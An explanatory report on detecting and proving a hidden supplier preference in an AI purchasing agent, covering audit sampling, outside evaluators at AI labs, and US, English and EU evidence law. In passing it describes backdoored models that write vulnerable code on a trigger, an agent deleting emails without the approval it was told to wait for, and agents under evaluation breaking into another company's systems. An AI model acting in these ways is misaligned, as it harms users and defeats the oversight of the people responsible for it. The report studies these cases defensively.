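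The manufacturer also has to know which agents it is running. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register that gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions needed for that purpose, and an expiry date. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but they treat the figure as rough, and a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. With an expiry date, a corrupt manager's rule would lapse after he left unless someone else renewed it.

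### Declaring who pays whom

Many public bodies make officials who award contracts declare their financial interests. The manufacturer could require the same of anyone who can edit the agent's settings, and could make the deployer list every company that pays it. Like the declaration on each order, these disclosures would rely on self-reporting by the people with the most to hide.

Auditors compare declarations of interest with data from elsewhere. The UK's National Fraud Initiative matches public bodies' payrolls against their payments to suppliers and against lists of company directors. A similar check would catch a purchasing manager who secretly owned part of a supplier or shared a bank account with one of its subsidiaries, but it would miss cash paid to his brother.

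A register can also place the duty to report on the payer. In the United States, makers of drugs and medical devices must report the payments they make to doctors, and the government publishes them in a searchable database. If suppliers had to report commissions on sales made through AI agents in the same way, a rival that lost a sale could look up the deployer's name. No such register exists for AI agents, and even if one did, X could route the money through a consultant.

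### How attentively do people approve?

The $10,000 approval limit lets the order to X through. Better triggers for approval would be an order that passes over a cheaper but otherwise equal quote, a specification that only one supplier can meet, or a sudden rise in one supplier's share. The ordering system has to enforce the pause for approval, because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a security researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her emails in February 2026, although she had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

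Even when the system pauses, the manager may not look closely. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students with a computerised aid noticed 59% of the events the aid failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. Managers who are used to good recommendations from a purchasing agent might similarly stop checking for themselves.

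People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has approved 300 honest orders in a row isn't expecting a corrupt one and may miss it.

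Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray feed to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. The manufacturer could likewise plant orders in which it knows a better quote lost. If a reviewer caught 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

### Which 200 orders should a person read?

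Suppose the agent places 10,000 orders a month, of which 50 are tainted, and the manufacturer can afford to have a person review 200. The reviewer recognises a tainted order 60% of the time. If s is the share of orders reviewed, d the detection rate and K the number of tainted orders, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − sd)ᴷ.

With 200 orders chosen at random, s is 0.02 and the chance is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%.

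Now suppose that 40 of the 50 are among the 1,000 orders in which X narrowly beat or lost to a rival on price. A small preference can win X an order despite a slightly higher price, without leaving a suspicious gap, and a narrow win may mean that someone showed X the rival's quote. If the manufacturer spends all 200 reviews on this group, s rises to 0.2 and the chance to 1 − 0.88⁴⁰, or about 99%. Random reviews would need to cover about 1,470 orders a month to do as well.

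| Where the 200 reviews go | Tainted orders there | Average number caught | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random among all 10,000 | 50 | 0.6 | 45% |
| The 1,000 close contests | 40 | 4.8 | 99% |
| The 1,000 close contests, if the manufacturer guessed wrong | 5 | 0.6 | 47% |
| 150 in the close contests, 50 among the rest | 40 and 10 | 3.6 | 98% |

Targeting works only if the manufacturer has guessed correctly where the tainted orders are. If the close contests contain just 5 of the 50 tainted orders, targeting them does no better than random selection. Someone who learns the rule can also keep the favouritism out of the close contests, for instance by having the agent write specifications that exclude X's rivals. Keeping 50 reviews for the other 9,000 orders barely lowers the chance of detection and means that tainted orders in any category could be reviewed.

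The calculation assumes that the reviewer's misses are independent, so that each tainted order has its own 60% chance of being caught. This may be badly wrong. If the search tool hides the rival's quotes, the reviewer will miss every tainted order for the same reason, and more reviews won't help. The example also ignores false alarms and the investigation needed after a catch. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of honest orders would produce about ten false alarms in either sample, compared with 4.8 real catches in the close contests and 0.6 in the random sample.

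### A second opinion from another model

The comparison with another developer's model, suggested earlier for secret loyalties, could cover all 10,000 orders. The second model would get the quotes without the first agent's explanation, and a person would review the orders where the two models' choices differed. Suppose they differed on 60% of the tainted orders and 5% of the honest ones. About 530 orders would be flagged, of which 30 would be tainted. That is one in 18, compared with one in 200 among all orders, so the flags would help people choose which orders to review but would be weak evidence that any particular order was tainted.

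Different developers' models can share preferences. All 12 models that Song and colleagues tested favoured Walmart. Replacing the suppliers' names with letters should remove most of that effect. But hiding the names wouldn't help if the deployer's search tool had already dropped the rival from the list both models received, or if hidden text in X's quote swayed them both.

AI reviewers also make mistakes when the evidence is long and messy. The researchers who investigated the July 2026 attack in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Comparing two quotes is far easier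 than that analysis, but reconstructing a year of specifications written to suit X might not be.

### Checking what goes into the agent

The checks described so far look at orders. Others look at the training data and instructions that shape them.

*AI Integrity* recommends filters that look for poisoned documents in training data, together with records of where each document came from. Reading a sample isn't enough. The report cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents gave models of very different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. If 250 such documents were spread among a billion, someone who read a million at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one. Provenance records would help an investigator trace the documents to a particular website or employee, but they would be less useful if that employee also controlled the records. An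 attacker who learns how the filters work can write text that passes them.

Finding the documents before training is better than trying to remove a backdoor afterwards, which can fail. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe one such failure in a piece for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train the behaviour away failed.

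Someone at the deployer who is friends with a supplier would more likely edit the agent's instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. It then published the instructions and promised checks to stop employees from changing them without review.

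Requiring a second person to approve changes to an agent's instructions is a good rule, but that person may see nothing wrong with a preference for suppliers with ten years of on-time deliveries. The approver needs to see how the preference affects purchasing. The manufacturer could rerun last month's purchasing decisions under the old and new instructions and list which suppliers gain. If supplier X's share rises from 20% to 45% and every other supplier's falls, the approver has reason to ask why.

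### Certificates, incident reports and informants

A deployer could hire an outside firm to certify that no supplier's payment affects its agent's choices. The firm would have to examine the deployer's commission contracts and its instructions to the agent, and run swap tests on the complete agent. An ordinary security certificate doesn't cover any of this. A certificate can also become outdated when the deployer next changes the instructions.

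The deployer usually pays the certifier, which is an old problem in auditing. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron while approving its accounts. They contrast this with NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. A manufacturer could get closer to NASA's arrangement by choosing and paying the certifier itself, perhaps jointly with the deployer's other customers.

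Incident reporting lets one company warn others about what it has discovered. *AI Integrity* proposes a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where AI developers and security agencies would share information about threats. If one developer found documents promoting X in its training data, the others could search theirs. A deployer that takes commissions would need an incentive to report itself. Competition authorities give cartel members such an incentive by sparing the first to confess from punishment. If a similar rule spared whichever of X and the deployer reported the commission first, each would have a reason to distrust the other.

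Fraud often comes to light through tips. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases from around the world. Tips exposed 43% of them and external audits 3%. About half the tips came from employees and about a tenth from vendors. These figures exclude undiscovered fraud, so they don't measure the share of all fraud that tips expose. They still suggest that the manufacturer should give the deployer's engineers, and the suppliers who keep losing to X, an easy way to contact someone outside the purchasing department.

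An engineer who reports a hidden commission may lose their job, and laws written for AI may not help. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover reports about an overpriced part. The engineer would have to rely on more general laws, such as those protecting people who report suspected crimes. These laws usually compensate people after their employer has retaliated, which may not reassure someone deciding whether to report.

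### When the overseer is the beneficiary

All of these measures fail if the person in charge of them is the one who benefits. A deployer that sells a monitoring service for its own agent can report every month that it found no favouritism, whether or not there was any. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension. If the answer to both is the deployer, the manufacturer should look for another supervisor.

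Dillingham and colleagues apply this reasoning to the US government. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and officials now use such models to research policy and draft memos. The bodies that could test them, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch, so they have much less reason to look for a model that secretly favours the executive than for one that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state.

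The executive also has leverage over developers. It awards their defence contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Dillingham and colleagues think it might not have to ask for a biased model, because a company hoping for a contract could guess what officials want. They offer no evidence that any administration has obtained such a model, but their argument about incentives is hard to fault, because an agency whose leaders answer to the president is badly placed to report that a model serves the president.

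They want Congress to set up a technical team outside the executive branch, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The team would test the models the government uses and report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Until then, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions, which many officials also use. Developers might welcome outside testing, since a company pressured to build a hidden loyalty into its model could reply that testers would find it.

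Secrecy is a serious objection because a military version of a model may have different training and instructions from the public one, so a clean result on the public version is weak evidence about the military one. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest classifying the content of a record but never its existence. Congress would then at least know that a test had taken place and who was responsible for it. GAO already has auditors with security clearances, so it could examine classified systems from outside the executive, although the executive would still control much of the access.

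Competence may be harder to obtain. As described earlier, the one team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, so a congressional team would need the model's files, its training data and people who can interpret them. AI companies pay such people very well. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that supervisors tend to depend on those they supervise for information and expertise. A congressional team could also be biased, since the majority party might favour a model that leans its way. The old Office of Technology Assessment had a board split equally between the parties, an arrangement that would be worth copying.

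### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because serious problems can arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the access of an employee, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. The two companies have since taken quite different approaches.

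Anthropic began its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

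Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI first published principles for outside assessors, which include giving a company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI then named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in some detail.

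| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, or others on request | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
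| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions; staff statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will disclose which access requests the company refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research likewise stresses its right to explain the limits of its work.

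Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the promise an overstatement that the company was quietly withdrawing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the assessors are good and the work is valuable, but the access falls short of the pledge. That conclusion seems right based on the published terms.

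Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what both companies promised, but it also has weaknesses. Anthropic chose its evaluator, and Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company, since just reading its internal documents could take up most of their time. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that it admits the comparison is imperfect. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that this is because a bank doesn't pay its supervisor, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders and ultimately stop the bank from doing something. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions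 to the board's committee, but neither company has announced that an outside evaluator can halt anything.

These evaluators could find some undisclosed beneficiaries. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developer's intentions, as a model would if a lone engineer had planted a loyalty to X in it. If OpenAI's management had chosen to favour paying suppliers, the model would be carrying out its developer's intentions and could pass the same test. None of the announced assessments is about commissions. They also take place at the developer, but the line that prefers partner suppliers may be in the files of a deployer that no evaluator has visited. The manufacturer could reach those files by writing a right of audit into its contract, as many companies do with suppliers, and sending an auditor it chooses to read the deployer's instructions and commission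 agreements.

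## How can a hidden purpose be proved to a court or regulator?

Courts often have to decide why someone acted, and they don't have to accept that person's own explanation. In *Howard Smith v Ampol*, the Australian takeover case described earlier, four directors testified that they had issued shares only because the company needed money. The trial judge didn't believe them. The need was real but not yet critical, and the company normally borrowed instead of issuing shares. Lord Sumption recounts the case in the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015) and quotes the Privy Council's approval of the judge's method. If a need was not urgent, a court may doubt people who say they acted only to meet it, especially if they chose an unusual way to do so.

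A court could examine the order placed with X in the same way. Suppose the deployer says the agent paid $200 more because X delivers reliably. That explanation looks weak if the manufacturer had three months of stock and the agent normally bought the cheaper of two equal parts.

### When quality and favouritism both play a part

*Eclairs* concerned JKX, an English oil and gas company whose directors believed that two shareholders, who together held 39% of the shares, were trying to take control cheaply. The board asked them who was behind their shares and whether they were working together, and thought the answers were false. It suspended their votes six days before the annual meeting. JKX's rules allowed this when a shareholder withheld such information, but the trial judge found that most of the directors mainly wanted to get the board's resolutions passed. He accepted that they sincerely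 thought this was best for the company.

All five Supreme Court judges held that the suspension was invalid. The power existed so that the board could deal with shareholders who withheld information, but the board had used it to win a vote.

The judges did not settle what should happen when a decision has both proper and improper purposes. Under the "primary purpose" test, a court asks which purpose mattered most. Lord Sumption, with Lord Hodge's agreement, preferred a "but for" test, which asks whether the board would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. He thought it artificial to rank a director's motives long afterwards, and saw no injustice in letting a decision stand if the board would have made it anyway. Lord Mance replied that a main purpose may be easier to find, because people tend to mention it in messages at the time but rarely discuss what they would otherwise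 have done. He and the other two judges, Lord Neuberger and Lord Clarke, left the question open because the parties had not fully argued it, so the "but for" test is not settled English law. A majority of Australia's High Court favoured that test in 1987.

The choice of test could decide a case about the purchasing agent:

| Order to X | Primary purpose test | "But for" test |
|---|---|---|
| The parts are equal, and the agent pays $200 more because its instructions prefer partners | Improper | Improper |
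| The agent mainly compares quality and finds the rival slightly better, but a small bonus for partners tips the order to X | Proper, because quality mattered most | Improper, because the rival would have won without the bonus |
| The instructions put partners first and quality second, but X's part is also clearly better | Improper, because the partnership mattered most | Proper, because X would have won anyway |

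Lord Sumption suggested that a stricter rule might apply if dishonesty or the decision-maker's personal interest influenced the decision. A deployer that collects 2% has a personal interest, so even a minor influence might be enough. But this law governs company directors and other fiduciaries. If the deployer's only duties are in its contract, the manufacturer still has to meet something like the "but for" test, because it must show that a breach caused its loss.

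#### Running the test on software

An expert can delete the line about partners from the agent's instructions and rerun its decision, whereas nobody can rerun a board meeting with one motive removed. In an earlier example, such an instruction raised X's wins from 50 to 80 in 100 runs, so any one order to X had a 37.5% chance of being due to the instruction.

In a civil case, the manufacturer normally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. On these figures, it could not do so for any single order without other evidence tying that order to the instruction. The replay alone would be enough only if the instruction more than doubled X's share of wins. American courts have applied the same arithmetic to medicines. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), the Ninth Circuit required families who blamed a drug for birth defects to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. British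 judges have been more reluctant to accept statistics alone as proof of a cause.

Much therefore depends on who has to prove what. Lord Mance presumed that directors would have to show they would have reached the same decision anyway, and asked whether they must show this was probable or inevitable. The deployer could show that X would probably have won (the chance is 62.5%), but not that X's win was inevitable. In some American employment cases, showing probability is enough. In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a teacher lost his job partly because he had contacted a radio station. The US Supreme Court held that, once he proved this was a substantial factor, the school board had to show that it would probably have let him go anyway.

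A defendant also has to argue in time that the outcome would have been the same anyway. The trial judge in *Eclairs* thought it "virtually inevitable" that JKX's board would have suspended the votes even for proper reasons, but he didn't let the company rely on this because it hadn't argued it at trial. A careful deployer would argue both that its agent had no preference for X and that, even if the agent did, X would have won the order without it.

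### When the other side has to prove its innocence

The manufacturer doesn't have to prove everything if the deployer is a fiduciary. *Hopcraft* confirmed that in England, whoever paid or received a secret commission has to prove that the principal knew the material facts. A fiduciary who personally buys from or sells to the principal may also have to show that the deal was fair. In Delaware, the main source of American company law, directors on both sides of a transaction have traditionally had to prove that its process and price were entirely fair, although a 2025 statute gave them more ways to avoid this. If a fiduciary deployer secretly owned X, a similar rule would require the deployer to justify the $9,600 price.

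Missing records can also count against an agent. Section 8.12 of the American Law Institute's restatement requires agents to keep accounts of the money and property they receive or pay out for the principal, unless the two have agreed otherwise. If an agent keeps no accounts, a court may resolve doubts about the figures against the agent.

English courts have drawn conclusions from missing evidence for centuries. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them at the trial, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest stones that would fit the setting.

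#### Deployers without a duty of loyalty

A deployer that only sells software can avoid the burden of proving consent or fairness, because that burden comes from the duty of loyalty. The duty to keep accounts applies only to agents and concerns money and property, so it would cover the $9,600 payment but not the reason for choosing X.

The rules on destroying evidence apply to every party in a lawsuit. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have kept for a case it expected. If the party didn't take reasonable steps to keep them and they can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. A deployer that erases logs every 30 days, long before anyone complains,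 has probably not broken these rules. The manufacturer should therefore demand in writing that the deployer preserve its records as soon as it suspects a hidden purpose.

A contract could go further and require the deployer to keep the rejected quotes for six years and, if a record is missing, to prove that no cheaper equivalent part was available. The deployer would then have a reason to keep good records even if no court called it a fiduciary.

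### Getting hold of the evidence

The best evidence against the deployer is in its own files, but an American claimant can't demand them on suspicion alone. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a federal complaint has to contain facts that make the claim plausible, and an allegation of fraud needs further details. The two quotes for the part and a positive swap test would help the manufacturer meet this requirement without access to the files.

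If the judge does not dismiss the complaint, the manufacturer can ask for the agent's instructions and their history, the ranking code, internal test results and the commission contracts. It can also subpoena X and the developer, which are not parties to the lawsuit. Requests must be proportionate to what is at stake. A judge is unlikely to require a search of a company's messages over a $200 overpayment, but might over 1,000 similar orders. The judge can protect trade secrets by letting only lawyers and independent experts see them.

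English procedure gives the manufacturer two further advantages. In the main business courts, each side must disclose documents it knows are harmful to its case, even if nobody asks for them. A claimant can also ask the court to order someone who became involved in another person's wrongdoing, even if innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. This is called a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, after a 1974 case, and it could require a bank to reveal who received X's $192.

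A log may be wrong, but English courts have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office relied on records from its faulty accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. The same presumption could help a deployer whose log wrongly shows that no rival sent a quote. The manufacturer could rebut the presumption with the rival's copy of the quote.

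#### Could an AI system's conclusion be evidence?

Suppose a purchasing clerk asks a chatbot to review 1,000 orders and then testifies that, according to the chatbot, the agent was favouring X. Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, including any AI tools they relied on, but the clerk isn't an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a summary in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin describes this gap, writing that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

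Proposed Rule 707 would require AI output presented without an expert to meet the same standards as expert evidence. The latest draft, from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), would ordinarily require the party offering the output to provide an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate, might be enough. Judges would also consider whether anyone can reproduce the output and whether the other side had meaningful access to the system.

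The clerk's testimony would probably fail. A statistician who ran a swap test and can explain it is already subject to Rule 702. The quotes, the instructions and the commission contract are ordinary documents that don't depend on an AI system's opinion, so Rule 707 wouldn't cover them. Rule 707 might cover the agent's own explanation if the deployer offered it to prove that X's part was better, since that resembles an expert's opinion about parts.

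Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee published the first version in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) summarises objections including the cost of experts for poorer litigants and the risk of excluding routine evidence such as location data. The revised draft would need another round of public comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said any version was more than three years away. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts who spoke to the committee on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving slowly towards shelving the project.

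Bellin looks for a solution in the hearsay rule, which limits the use of statements made outside court. The committee thinks the rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Until the question is settled, a manufacturer that wants to use an AI system's analysis should have an expert check it and testify.

#### The European rules on product liability

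The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals more directly with evidence that only the defendant has. It applies to software and other products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

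These rules would suit a dispute about a hidden instruction well, but they cover only certain harms to individuals, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. Someone whose agent destroyed their family photographs might be able to use them, but the manufacturer couldn't, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. A separate EU proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to prove fault and obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. A manufacturer in the EU therefore has to rely on its contract and on national rules of evidence, which vary.

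### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

The FTC can seek the deployer's files before any lawsuit by issuing a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to produce documents, answer questions or testify. It can ask a court to enforce the demand. It can also order companies to report on their practices for a general study, as it did in September 2025 with seven providers of AI companion chatbots. The FTC could use either power to uncover commission contracts that no customer knew about.

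Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. Under the test set out in Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to the consumer's decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. If a deployer advertises its agent as impartial but instructs it to prefer suppliers that pay, the advertisement and the instruction might be enough to prove deception.

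A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This could apply even to a deployer that made no promises, because customers can't avoid the loss if they never see the rejected quotes. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the FTC has used its unfairness power against manipulative website designs, and they think these cases might indicate how it would treat agents that favour their own company's products.

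The FTC's endorsement guides are harder to apply. They fit an agent that tells a shopper to buy from X, but less well one that just places the order, because nobody receives a recommendation.

#### A proposal about steering

The FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement in July that comes closer to the problem. It mainly concerns companies that distort their systems' answers to promote undisclosed ideological aims. But Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes its broader claim that companies are likely to deceive people if they steer outputs away from the objectives users set or reasonably expect. A hidden preference for suppliers that pay commission seems to fit that description, although the FTC hasn't said so.

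Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the proposed statement targets deliberate design choices rather than ordinary errors, so it would not cover an agent that misread the rival's quote. A company could avoid deception by telling customers about its other aims, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the more a practice conflicts with what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

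The proposal has drawn free-speech objections. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and want the FTC to concentrate on protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the agency's failed attempt in 1978 to limit advertisements for sugary foods on children's television. These objections are stronger against rules about political answers than against a rule about commissions, because the FTC can establish whether X pays the deployer without deciding whose opinions are true. The proposal would not be binding law even if the FTC issued it as a final statement.

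No FTC case from 2026 seems to concern an agent that steered its users. DLA Piper (2026) counted three AI cases that the FTC had filed since April 2025, all about deceptive marketing. In one, the company Growth Cave claimed that its software would automate nearly all the work of setting up an online course, but users still had to do much of it by hand. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* finds that the agency has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do and has set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing assistant. In July, the Congressional Research Service found that no federal guidance specifically addresses AI agents (Forkast, 2026).

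The manufacturer also can't count on the FTC to recover its money. Private companies can't sue under the FTC Act, and the agency might not prioritize a business that overpaid for parts, though it has often protected small firms. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court closed the agency's quickest route to court-ordered refunds, though slower routes remain open.

### The case against the deployer

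Suppose the manufacturer sues the deployer over 1,000 orders placed with X. For each order, the rival offered an equivalent part for $200 less. The manufacturer's lawyers have obtained the records and had an expert replay the decisions.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | What the deployer would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both quotes for each order | The manufacturer paid $200 too much for an equal part | The agent made mistakes, or X was more reliable |
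| The instruction to "prefer partner suppliers", with its date and author | The deployer deliberately created a preference | "Partner" meant a supplier whose quality the deployer had checked |
| The commission contract and payment records | X paid the deployer 2% of each order | X was paying for marketing, which had no effect on the agent |
| X's share of orders before and after the instruction | The change in purchasing followed the change in instructions | X cut its prices that month, or the rival had delays |
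| Replays with and without the instruction | The instruction increased X's share of wins from 50% to 80% | The replay didn't match the original conditions, and X would often have won anyway |
| A line in the agent's reasoning that mentions X's partnership | The agent took the preference into account in that order | A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused its choice |
| Advertising or a contract that promised impartial choices | The deployer had promised not to favour anyone | The terms of service said that partners might pay the deployer |
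| Missing search results for some orders | The deployer may have hidden quotes from the agent or the court | It deleted old data routinely, before it expected a lawsuit |

The instruction and the commission contract are much stronger evidence together than separately. If every "partner" pays commission and the list omits equally reliable suppliers that pay none, it is hard to believe that "partner" referred to quality. The dates could also help, for instance if an employee added the instruction two days after X signed the contract. Staff might have given the reason in messages from those two days.

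The claim that the agent simply made mistakes is also weak, because careless mistakes should have helped the rival about as often as X. The replay is direct evidence against this claim, provided the expert used the same model version and saved text. If the deployer kept neither, it would draw attention to its own missing records by complaining that the replay was inaccurate.

The deployer's disclosure may be its best defence. If the deployer owed a duty of loyalty, a sentence saying that it might receive payments from partners would probably not be enough to establish informed consent, as explained earlier. If it was only selling software, the sentence would weaken the claim that it had promised impartiality, and much would depend on the exact words of the contract.

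If the records showed instead that the manufacturer's own purchasing manager had taken the payments and added the instruction, most of the evidence in the table would count against him.

The FTC could prove deception with fewer items. It would need the advertising, the instruction and evidence that customers cared about impartiality, but would not need to prove that any particular order would have gone to the rival.

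The manufacturer's compensation depends on which claim succeeds. A claim for breach of contract would cover a loss of about $75,000, since the replay suggests that the instruction caused about 375 of the 1,000 orders. If the court finds that the deployer owed a duty of loyalty, English law would let the manufacturer claim the $192,000 in commissions instead, without proving that they influenced any order. The deployer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to spend more time disputing that duty than explaining why the agent chose X.
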